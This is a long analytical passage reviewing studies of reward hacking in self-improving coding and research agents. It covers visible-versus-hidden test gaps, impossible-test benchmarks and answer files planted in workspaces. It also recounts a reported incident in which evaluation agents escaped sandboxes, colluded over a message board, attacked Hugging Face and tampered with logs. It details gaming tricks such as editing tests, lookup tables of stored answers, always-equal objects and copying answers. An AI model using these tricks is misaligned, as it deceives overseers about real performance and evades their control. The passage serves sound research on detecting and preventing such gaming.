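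### Repairs that reject honest work

The loop's first version of the KernelBench repairs was unusable because, at the end of the run, it rejected every honest solution as well as every attack in the test set. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had used the reference program as the solver. That program never used the standard PyTorch function for loading custom kernels, so the loop did not detect when a repair blocked that function.

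The researchers then showed the fixer an honest kernel that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The change restored the honest pass rates in the table without letting any of the test attacks through. But when they applied the same change to the scoring code from round 5, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks rose from 0% to 61%. The earlier 0% came from a check that rejected honest and dishonest kernels alike, so an attack success rate means little without the pass rate for honest work.

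On Terminal Bench, where a language model did act as the solver, honest passes still fell by 11 percentage points. In a task about debugging a logistic regression (a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes), the fixer added a test that compared part of the calculation with a reference. The test blocked agents that faked the result, but it also rejected honest solutions that had added a standard safeguard against overfitting. Such errors are especially harmful in a self-improvement loop, because an unusual solution may be exactly the kind the loop is meant to find.

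### What a success rate of zero can show

The loop can be badly wrong when it declares a task robust. In one variant, the hacker could not read the KernelBench scoring code and the fixers did not share repairs. The loop declared the matrix task robust after two rounds because its hacker, which was weaker than Claude Opus 4.7, found no more attacks. Opus 4.7 then attacked the task as successfully as before the repairs, with rates of 44% and 61%.

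The full version stopped all the test attacks from round 8 onward, but its hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. Unlike the stronger models, that hacker could read the scoring code. Keeping the code unreadable may therefore still be necessary after the repairs, since attacks could succeed again if it leaked.

The number of attacks also limits the conclusion. Each stronger model made 49 attacks of its own. If these were independent, zero successes put the true success rate below about 6%, with 95% confidence. The threshold of 12 also does not count smaller false gains, which matter in a loop because a kernel with a false speedup of 1.3 can displace an honest one with a speedup of 1.2.

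Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks on KernelBench once and rescored the same submissions after each repair. They argue that this is equivalent to repeating the attacks, because the attackers never saw the scoring code or learned whether they had passed. That is reasonable for a one-off test, but a self-improvement loop returns a score after every round, so an agent can notice that an exploit has stopped working and try another.

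Repairs can also make an evaluator easier to attack. In a Terminal Bench variant where the hacker could not read the tests, the success rate for reported exploits, excluding honest solutions, rose from 43% to 51% after the repairs. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the exploits took advantage of code that the repairs had added.

The Berkeley team's repair loop, which alternates BenchJack's attacks with patches, also depends on its attacker. It lowered the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to less than 10% on four benchmarks, and to zero on OSWorld and the web-browsing benchmark WebArena within three rounds. The team had chosen benchmarks without fatal design flaws, and the zeros mean only that BenchJack found no further exploit. Such audits can also test evaluators written by agents, provided someone repeats the audits when stronger attackers become available.

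## Visible and hidden scores compared as agents keep optimizing

Besides attacking the scoring code directly, researchers can let an agent optimize one score, keep a second score hidden and see whether the two rise together. Three studies from 2026 did this, the first two by the same four researchers at the company Weco AI. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, covers GPU kernels and programming-contest problems. Their next study, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), had agents write whole programs, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. In *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pressed agents for a higher score on tests whose answers were in the agents' workspace.

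The hidden score did not influence the search in any of the three studies. The agents never saw it, and the loop did not use it to decide which version to keep.

### What the gap contains

For a candidate *c*, the visible-hidden gap is

Δ(*c*) = *V*(*c*) − *H*(*c*),

where *V* is the score on the visible tests and *H* the score on the hidden ones. If a web server passes 100% of the visible tests but only 25% of the hidden ones, for example, Δ = 100 − 25 = 75 percentage points.

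Zhao and colleagues call this quantity the reward hacking gap and treat any positive value as gaming. That inference is too quick. Let *v* be the share of new tests of the visible kind that the candidate would pass, and *h* the share of new tests of the hidden kind. Then

Δ = (*V* − *v*) + (*v* − *h*) + (*h* − *H*).

*V* − *v* is what the candidate gained by fitting or memorizing the particular visible tests, or by luck. *v* − *h* is the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of test, and *h* − *H* is the chance variation from which hidden tests were sampled.

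Suppose that the web server would pass 95% of new tests of the visible kind and that its hidden score is accurate. Then 5 points of the 75-point gap come from fitting the visible tests, and 70 come from the hidden tests being harder. A server that had stored the answers to the visible tests might have the same gap but pass only 30% of new tests of that kind, in which case 70 points would come from the stored answers and 5 from difficulty. Gaming can also leave no gap at all if the trick works on both sets of tests, like the solver that returns the target.

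The studies chose their hidden tests differently, and only Chen and colleagues identified gaming without using the two scores.

| Benchmark | Visible score | Hidden score | What the researchers count as gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench tasks | Speed of the kernel alone | Training speed of a whole model that uses the kernel | Visible score improves, hidden score does not |
| ALE-Bench (contest problems) | Result on a limited set of cases | Result on the full hidden set | Visible score improves, hidden score does not |
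| SpecBench | Tests of single features | Tests that combine features | Any positive gap |
| AgentPressureBench (Chen and colleagues) | Result on data with answers in the workspace | Result on other data from the same source | Code that uses the answers as a shortcut |

### Kernels that are faster only on their own

The workshop study used 43 kernel tasks and 10 ALE-Bench problems, in which the model writes a program to find good schedules, packings or similar solutions. It tested each of three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) in five configurations, with three 100-step runs per task, for a total of 2,385 runs. At each step, the model proposed edits, and the loop scored them on the visible tests and chose which version to build on.

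In 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. Without any countermeasure, this happened in 70.5% of kernel runs for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Some edits behind such figures are plainly gaming, such as the paper's examples of kernels that work only for a few input sizes and edits that change the numerical precision of the whole program. But the definition can also cover a kernel that legitimately speeds up its operation. If an operation takes up 2% of a model's training time and the agent makes it 1.8 times as fast, training takes 0.98 + 0.02/1.8 ≈ 0.991 of its former time, an improvement of about 0.9%. Normal variation in the measurements can easily hide an improvement that small, and the study would then label the kernel as gaming.

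The average gaps are not enough to show whether agents gamed the visible tests. In the kernel runs without a countermeasure, the visible improvement exceeded the hidden improvement by 0.70 to 0.96 times the baseline performance, depending on the model. The honest kernel in the example has a gap of 0.80 − 0.009 ≈ 0.79, which is within that range.

Timing noise raises the rate because the study required no minimum improvement. Suppose every version is exactly as fast as the original, and each is equally likely to be timed as slightly faster or slightly slower. After ten versions, the chance that at least one looks faster is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. The hidden measurement then has an even chance of showing no gain, so about half of these searches would count as gaming. Gaps as large as 0.70 cannot come mainly from timing noise, but a tiny gap adds as much to the rate as a large one.

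On ALE-Bench, the visible and hidden cases belong to the same contest problem, and the researchers describe gaming as overfitting the visible cases. The 46.8% figure is therefore easier to interpret than the kernel figure. It is also less precise, because there were only ten problems and the rates for single models had margins of up to 19 points either way.

### From 10 steps to 100

On the kernel tasks, the study reports a rise from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The abstract calls these figures reward hacking rates, but the results section describes them as the share of tasks with a visible gain minus the share with a hidden gain. This difference is smaller than the reward hacking rate whenever some runs improve only the hidden score. That may be why 57.8% is below the overall figure of 73.8%, even though every run lasted 100 steps.

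The rise is consistent with agents building on early exploits, which is how the researchers interpret it, but it could also occur without any honest solution being lost. Suppose that at step 10, 50 of 100 tasks show a visible gain and 24 show a hidden one, a difference of 26. At step 100, 90 show a visible gain and 32 show a hidden one, a difference of 58. The extra search has produced eight more real improvements and many more apparent ones. Determining whether longer searches do harm therefore requires tracking the hidden score itself over time, as well as its distance from the visible score.

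In a countermeasure called retrospection, the model reviewed the search history, including code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If the answer was yes, the loop added a warning to later prompts. The table gives the gaming rates, averaged over the three models.

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
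| After 10% of steps, chosen at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped with kernels but reviewing 10% or 20% did not, and there is no obvious reason for the difference. Reviewing every new best score had the lowest rate on kernels and the highest on ALE-Bench, so a developer could not use these results to choose a setting for a new task. Retrospection also did not change the selection rule, so the loop still favored any version with a higher visible score.

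### SpecBench: features that work separately

SpecBench gives an agent a written specification, starter code and visible tests. The reference solutions for its 30 tasks range from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines. In the database task, each visible test checks one command, such as selecting columns, joining two tables or grouping rows. The hidden tests combine these commands in a single query. They are demanding but fair, because the specification includes a warning that users will combine features and the reference solution passes both sets of tests.

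Across about 2,000 runs, the models passed nearly all the visible tests, while their hidden scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for models that did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 90th-percentile gap, which nine out of ten runs stay below, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the abstract gives 28), or about 8 points for every doubling. However, length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

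Changing the search method did not eliminate the gap between visible and hidden scores. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had its largest gap with a method that always keeps the version with the best visible score. OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest gap with AIDE, a tree search that branches out from the best version so far. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either, and the worst gaps grew in several settings.

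One run on the C compiler task shows how selecting by visible score can discard real work. Codex first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through the existing compiler GCC and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The new version looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE chose this version because its visible score was higher, but would have chosen the genuine compiler if it had selected by hidden score.

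Such deliberate exploits were rare when the researchers categorized the finished programs. Far more often, the agent had written each feature separately. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table. The agent had built what the visible tests checked and neglected the rest of the specification. *Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested* calls a similar failure "building to the test" and distinguishes it from reward hacking, since the agent legitimately passes the check but doesn't deliver what the user asked for.

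### Separating difficulty from gaming in SpecBench

Zhao and colleagues are right that a correct program would pass both the visible and hidden tests, so a gap between the two scores shows that the program is incomplete. They also conclude that the agent must have gamed the visible tests, but this doesn't follow, because an agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would leave the same gap.

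The researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set and kept the hidden set unchanged. If the agents had merely lacked a reason to combine features, this should have closed the gap between visible and hidden scores. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which is a single failed test because the task has only 11 hidden tests. But the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. The researchers conclude that some combinations are hard to program. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation.

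Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler under human supervision, using a large collection of test programs that came with GCC. Nobody had optimized this compiler on SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Because the visible tests played no part in its development, nearly all of this gap must come from differences between the two sets of tests. Most of the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs, which the GCC collection never tested for.

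This result suggests that Zhao and colleagues' measure can be well above zero without anyone gaming the visible tests. They present it as evidence that reward hacking also affects work supervised by people, a claim it supports less well. On the same task, the median gap for agents using AIDE was 55 points. Subtracting 14.5 from 55 would not show how much of that gap came from gaming, because a weaker compiler could lose more on the hidden tests without any gaming.

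### Pressing agents for a higher public score

Chen and colleagues looked for gaming in the code instead of inferring it from the scores. They began with ten runs on census data, five each with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had to write a program that predicts one of two labels for each person. It received 600 training examples and 200 public test examples, all with answers, while the researchers withheld 200 private examples. After each round, a scripted user reported the public score and asked for an improvement.

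Every run reached 100% on the public examples, while private accuracy stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 first used the public answers as a shortcut after an average of 1.4 rounds, and Claude Opus 4.6 after 3.6. One GPT-5.4 program trained an ordinary model but returned the stored answers whenever the file contained them. It used the model on the private file, which had no answers. The shortcut raised the public score by about 19 points without lowering the private one.

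The main experiment, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks based on machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. Thirteen models each made three attempts per task, for 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds each. Chen and colleagues found the shortcut in 403 runs, or 30%. They give 462 in their conclusion, but 403 matches the rates they report for the model families.

GPT-5.4 used the answers in 97.1% of its runs and GPT-5.3 Codex in 91.2%. The rate was 61.0% for the four GPT models together and 27.3% for the five Claude models. DeepSeek R1 and the Llama models rarely used them, and Llama 3.3 70B never did. In runs where they used the answers, the GPT models started in round 10 on average and the Claude models in round 12. The GPT models mostly copied the answers into their predictions, while the Claude models more often trained on them.

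In the label study, models that did better on the private data used the shortcut more often. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty. In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps between visible and hidden scores. These results need not conflict, because finding and using an answer file takes skill, while failing to make features work together shows a lack of it. A developer who treated the gap as a measure of gaming would conclude from SpecBench that better models need less supervision, but the label study suggests they need more.

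Two of the tasks show that the size of the gap between public and private scores is a poor guide to the agent's method. In a task on converting Russian text into its spoken form, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the public answers and scored 1.00 on the public data and 0.97 on the private data. In a task on locating characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 also copied the public answers, but its program had no other way to make predictions, so it scored 1.00 on the public data and 0.00 on the private data.

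### How far the label study separates the causes

GPT-5.4 judged which programs used the shortcut. It saw the changed files but not the scores or the name of the model that wrote the code, so a large gap between the scores could not influence its judgments. Chen and colleagues had people check a sample of 214 rounds, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of reviewers on 197. It missed 15 exploits and raised 2 false alarms, which suggests that the true number of exploitative runs is somewhat higher than its count. GPT-5.4 was also one of the tested models, but it flagged its own programs at a very high rate, so there is no sign that it favored them.

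It is less clear whether the agents broke a rule. The instructions in the default prompt were to improve the benchmark score within the terms of the task, and they did not forbid using the public answers. They also mentioned a hidden private test, so a careful agent could have worked out that copying would not help. The 30% therefore does not measure the share of runs in which an agent knowingly disobeyed.

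Chen and colleagues varied the user's tone on three tasks with four of the models, so each row covers 12 runs. The default tone, "high," included messages such as "I need a clear score jump next round!!!" Private performance is a ranking from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Pressure | Used the answers by round 5 | Average round of first use | Private performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.0% | 19.67 | 0.92 |
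| Medium | 58.3% | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| High | 75.0% | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Hostile, with swearing | 41.7% | 12.17 | 0.31 |

Private performance was best when the user was polite. One likely reason is that a run ended as soon as the public score was perfect. An agent that copied the answers in round 4 had no more rounds to improve its model.

With the default prompt, all 12 runs used the answers. Nine did when the prompt described the public data as a held-out test set, and one did when it explicitly banned using the answers. The ban is easy to add and evidently effective with these models, but 12 runs is a small sample, and in a long search one violation can be enough to spoil the result.

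### Random splits and lucky winners

When researchers split one dataset at random into visible and hidden parts, neither part is systematically harder, so a large gap (visible score minus hidden score) means that the agent has tuned its model to the particular validation examples. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies research agents in this setting. When the visible and hidden tests are of different kinds, even the sign of the gap can mislead. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, attributes negative gaps to a harder test set, but a harder test set lowers the hidden score and makes the gap positive.

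Even when tests are split at random into visible and hidden sets, the scores are noisy, and picking the candidate with the highest visible score creates a gap between its two scores. If 100 candidates are equally good and each visible score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 5 points too high. A separate hidden test of the winner doesn't have this bias, so its hidden score will be about 5 points lower than its visible score, even though no candidate has memorized anything.

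Work on MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle competitions for agents, found that picking the final program by its test score instead of its validation score would raise the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. In such systems, agents often reported their own scores and drew their own validation data, so a mediocre program could be selected because of a lucky split or a bug. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) later tested how much of the reported overfitting came from these flaws.

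AIRA2 randomly splits the labeled data once. Agents train on 80%. The loop scores every candidate on another 10%, whose answers the agents cannot see, and uses the last 10% only to choose the final program. Scoring runs in a separate container. With this setup, the system's average position on the competition leaderboards rose from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorized data, caused the decline reported in earlier studies of longer searches. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tried hidden validation data on the same kind of task but had too few runs to draw firm conclusions.

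### Letting hidden scores choose the agent

AIRA2 uses hidden answers to guide the search for a program, and the Weco AI researchers have since used hidden scores to guide the search for a better agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes their system, AIDE², in which one agent rewrites the code of another. The rewritten agent works on a set of tasks with a fixed budget and sees only the visible scores. The loop then averages the hidden scores of its solutions and keeps the rewrite only if that average beats the previous best. Gaming the visible tests therefore doesn't help a rewrite get kept unless the same trick also raises the hidden scores.

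In an eight-day run, the loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues then measured gaming on kernel tasks not used in the selection. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. A drop is expected because the selection rule favors agents whose visible gains carry over to hidden tests, even though reducing gaming was not an explicit goal. However, we can't tell from one run how reliably this happens.

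However, the agent that writes new versions sees the average hidden scores of earlier ones, so it can overfit to them. The best average rose from 0.703 to 0.778, but part of that increase may be luck, because picking the highest of a hundred noisy scores favors lucky ones. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which the selection tasks didn't cover. That agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four.

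## Whether hiding the tests changes what agents do

Hidden tests can prevent leakage or reveal a false score afterward, and the `solver.py` example shows both uses. If the author moves all 100 lists and their answers out of the folder, the solver has no answer file to open. If the author leaves the folder as it is and holds back 20 new lists, the solver can still open the old file and score 100, and the author learns from the new lists only afterward that the score was false. The studies of visible and hidden scores all used hidden tests in this second way.

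It is hard to measure whether the first use works, because a program that passes the tests may solve the task or only game the tests, and someone has to read the code to find out which.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by making an honest pass impossible. It took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests so that they contradicted the task description. A one-off change alters a single expected result. For example, a test for a function that recognizes prime numbers might require it to reject 7. A conflicting change adds a second copy of a test with a different expected result, so the same input has to produce two different outputs.

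*ImpossibleBench* instructed the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that looked wrong. An agent that passes has therefore broken the instructions, so the pass rate serves as the gaming rate. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also confirmed that neither the official fix nor the unchanged program passed the altered tests. The benchmark has 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, each with both kinds of change.

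The study tested eight models, all since superseded. When GPT-5 was allowed to read and edit the test files, it passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The agents used four methods: editing the tests, writing code that recognized a test and returned the expected result, changing how the program compares values, and counting calls to a function so that the second call could return something different.

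The rates make some of this behavior look worse than it is. Claude Sonnet 3.7 corrected a test that the researchers had deliberately broken, and said so in its final message. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) notes that correcting a wrong test would arguably be desirable if the instructions did not forbid it. In a self-improvement loop, though, an agent that corrects tests on its own judgment still changes the score that determines what survives.

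### Full, read-only and no access

Zhong and colleagues ran the SWE-bench tasks with three levels of access to the tests. In the read-only setting, the system restored any changed test files before scoring, as *MELD* and Harmony Harness do.

| Access to the tests | Gaming on the impossible tasks | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | 54% for GPT-5 and 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 (conflicting tests) | 83% on average across models |
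| Read only | Editing tests no longer works, but the other three methods do | Restored after the drop with hidden tests |
| None | Near zero | Lower |

How much read-only access helps depends on how the model games the tests. On the conflicting tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful gaming. If Claude Opus 4.1 had given up whenever an edit failed, its gaming rate would have fallen from 50% to about 10% or less. GPT-5 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of its cases, so at least 23 points of its 54% gaming rate came from methods that a read-only file does not stop. These are rough estimates, since the shares combine runs with two scaffolds and an agent that cannot edit a test may try something else.

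An agent can still game tests in a read-only file, as one GPT-5 run shows. A test for the web framework Django required the same error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 noticed the contradiction and submitted a legitimate solution, which failed. After five failed submissions, it wrapped the error code in an object that counts as equal to any string, and the tests passed.

The near-zero rate with hidden tests follows almost directly from the design, because an agent that never sees the test has no reason to write a function that rejects 7. Hiding the tests removed the opportunity to game them, but the result doesn't show that it made the agents more honest. The few remaining passes may not have been gaming. According to Zhong and colleagues, most seem to have come from programs written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests.

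Hiding the tests also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. An agent can learn details from the tests that the description may leave out, such as the exact wording of an error message, and running them helps it find mistakes. But some of the lost passes may have come from gaming. The researchers read some of the runs on the original tasks that a model judge had flagged, and in most of them the agent had gamed the tests, either by editing them or by writing code to pass particular ones. Editing cannot account for most of the loss, because read-only access also prevents it, and performance recovered with read-only access.

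In a self-improvement loop, read-only tests preserve the most useful information for the agent but leave it many ways to game them. Tests the agent can't read are safer, though their scores can still reveal something about them.

### Feedback, instructions and permission to stop

Limiting agents to a single submission also reduced gaming. They normally had up to ten submissions per task and learned which tests had failed. Compared with a single submission, this raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but raised gaming on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. In the Django run, for example, GPT-5 began to game the test only after its honest submissions had failed. A self-improvement loop gives an agent many more rounds of submission and feedback.

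Stricter prompts reduced gaming much more on short problems than on realistic software. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 gamed 92% of the tests under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On SWE-bench, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Letting agents end the run by asking for human help worked better for some models. With this option, GPT-5's gaming rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Most loops don't allow this, and a loop that treats a request for help as a failed candidate would discard the agent's most honest answer.

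### Hidden tests as a detector in *EvilGenie*

*EvilGenie* uses hidden tests only to detect gaming. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and held out a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent. They gave the agent a folder with the problem, a file for the solution, a test script and the remaining test cases. The agent had ten minutes and could edit everything in the folder. They then compared three ways of detecting gaming: checking whether a program that passes all the visible tests fails a hidden one, having a model judge read the program, and checking whether the test files have changed.

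The three agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 well-defined problems, Codex and Gemini CLI each gamed the tests in 0.7% of cases, and Claude Code did so in 2.1%. On the other nine problems, the tests were wrong or accepted only one of several correct answers. Each agent stored the expected answers for two to four of these nine problems.

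The tables in *EvilGenie* contain about 14 cases of gaming. The hidden tests detected seven, in which the program passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. In four others the program passed every test, and in the remaining three it failed even the visible tests because the agent had stored only some of the answers. The hidden tests also flagged seven programs that the researchers did not count as gaming. Three of these were correct but too slow, one missed an unusual case, and three used heuristics, which are shortcuts that work on many inputs but do not solve the problem in general.

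The judges, which saw the problem and the finished program but not the tests, did better. Among the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 missed no gaming on well-defined problems and raised one false alarm. Hidden tests therefore had no missed cases to catch on those problems. GPT-5 missed two cases on the ambiguous problems, both involving an incorrect test. It could not see the test, so code written to match the wrong answer looked like an ordinary mistake.

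The comparison favors the judges somewhat. People reviewed only 27 problems, nearly all because at least one detection method had flagged the submission. Apart from a few spot checks, the researchers assumed the rest were honest, so any gaming that escaped every method would count as an honest attempt, not as a miss. Contest programs are also short and easy to judge. In *ImpossibleBench*, model judges caught 86 to 89% of gaming on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench, where the code is spread over many files.

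The check for changed files found little that mattered. Gemini CLI edited the test script once, but its solution was correct under the original script too. In five other cases, it deleted the script after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up.

### Why other hidden tests found large gaps

Hidden tests exposed much larger problems in *SpecBench*, where some programs passed every visible test but few or none of the hidden ones. One reason for the difference is that the hidden tests in *EvilGenie* are a random sample of the original tests, so they miss the same errors as the visible ones. Claude Code solved three problems with heuristics that passed both sets because neither contained an input that would make them fail.

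The number of hidden tests also matters. A heuristic that is right on 95% of the inputs the test author tends to choose has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing ten hidden tests. If it is right on 80%, the chance is about 11%. A table of stored answers would fail almost immediately. Random hidden tests therefore detect copied answers well but often miss programs that are nearly right or that share the test author's assumptions.

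A loop's designer can check whether an agent copied the answers by randomly splitting the tests into visible and hidden sets. Checking whether the program does what users need requires a different kind of test, such as the tests of combined features that Zhao and colleagues wrote for *SpecBench*.

The agents in *EvilGenie* also had less reason to game the tests. They worked for ten minutes, and nobody asked them to improve on the score they had reached. Chen and colleagues used a simulated user who kept demanding a higher score, and they found far more gaming. The two results are compatible, because there is little for a detector to find when few agents game the tests.

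### METR's comparison of two sets of tasks

The best-known evidence that visible scoring code encourages gaming concerns o3, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long replaced. METR, an organization that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, compared two of its task sets in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). An early version of o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and about 30% on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests that the rates may differ because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try.

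This compares two benchmarks that differed in more than the visibility of the scoring code. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the scaffolds differed. METR also searched for gaming differently. On RE-Bench, its staff inspected unusually high scores and then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found gaming. On HCAST, another model picked out suspicious runs for them to read. If that model had missed nine out of ten cases, the true HCAST rate would have been 7%, and the RE-Bench rate would have been about 4 times as high instead of 43 times. Visibility might explain the remaining difference, but so might task difficulty or the scaffolds.

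The experiments by Ai and colleagues and those with the Darwin Gödel Machine better isolate the effect of hiding the scoring code, because they compared visible and hidden versions on the same task.

METR also found that telling o3 not to cheat barely helped. On one RE-Bench task, it added four different instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. When asked to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, o3 still planned to game the scoring in most runs. After one such plan, METR asked o3 ten times whether it followed the user's intentions, and o3 answered "no" every time. The problem was evidently not a misunderstanding that a clearer prompt could fix.

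### Answers left within reach in 2026

More recent agents respond better to instructions, with at least one exception. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put a folder called `admin/` in the agent's workspace for each of 89 terminal tasks. The folder contained the reference solution, the scoring tests and a note explaining what these files were for. Software recorded any access to the files, so the result did not depend on a judge. The researchers varied one line in the prompt. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed the solution or the tests.

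| Model | No warning | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read `admin/` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

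The figures in the first column don't necessarily measure deliberate gaming, because an agent that explores its folder without a warning may not realize that it is doing anything wrong. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, reported this at the end and offered to redo the work without them. The second column is more informative, because a designer who doesn't know the flaw can give only a general warning about vulnerabilities. With that warning, four of the models still opened the files in 12 to 25% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often than with no warning.

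Even a precise ban was open to interpretation. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of `admin/`, but it ran the solution script, reasoning that the instruction only prohibited reading. Moving the files out of the workspace would have prevented this, whatever the model or the wording of the ban.

These rates show how often agents use material within reach, but they do not update METR's comparison, because every agent had the same access. They also depend heavily on the task. Roth and colleagues also ran every model in the table except Gemini on the two older benchmarks. The models gamed 78 to 100% of the impossible tasks in *ImpossibleBench* but at most 2% of those in *EvilGenie*. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but had the lowest rate on *ImpossibleBench*. A model therefore has no single gaming rate that a designer could apply to a new loop.

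The effect of difficulty also varied. Agents opened the planted files more often on harder tasks, where a ready-made solution saves more work, but in *ImpossibleBench* they gamed easier tasks more often. Passing an altered test there usually requires solving the rest of the task as well, so a weak agent may never get far enough for gaming to help.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a security evaluation called ExploitGym, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a repository of models and datasets. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organization Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behavior. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

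About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately, each in its own sandbox, but they communicated through an unapproved message board. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept such cheats and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents involved in the attack.

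METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR inferred this from what the agents wrote and did, and the investigators had limited time. The inference is still plausible, because the agents already had a way to cheat and needed only for the scorer to accept it.

The ExploitGym incident does not indicate how often agents in an ordinary self-improvement loop would attack a real system, because ExploitGym was a security evaluation. Nobody used its scores to choose which agents to build on, and its tasks involved breaking into software, so attacking a real system was closer to the assigned work than it would be in a loop that speeds up kernels. Gaming is also common in such evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 7.8 to 14.1% for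 five OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Agents have a reason to look for hidden scoring code, and containment determines where they can look. In *ImpossibleBench*, agents could not reach the hidden tests, and almost no gaming succeeded. The July incident shows what can happen when designers hide a scorer without containing the agents, whose search extended to another company's systems. Letting them read the scorer would have removed their reason to search, but it would also have helped them exploit any flaws in it, as METR suspects happened with o3 on RE-Bench.

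When a loop runs many agents in parallel, containment also has to cover the connections between them. One agent may learn little about a hidden scorer from its own attempts, but hundreds can pool what they learn. Limiting how many times each agent can be scored does not help much if the agents share their results.

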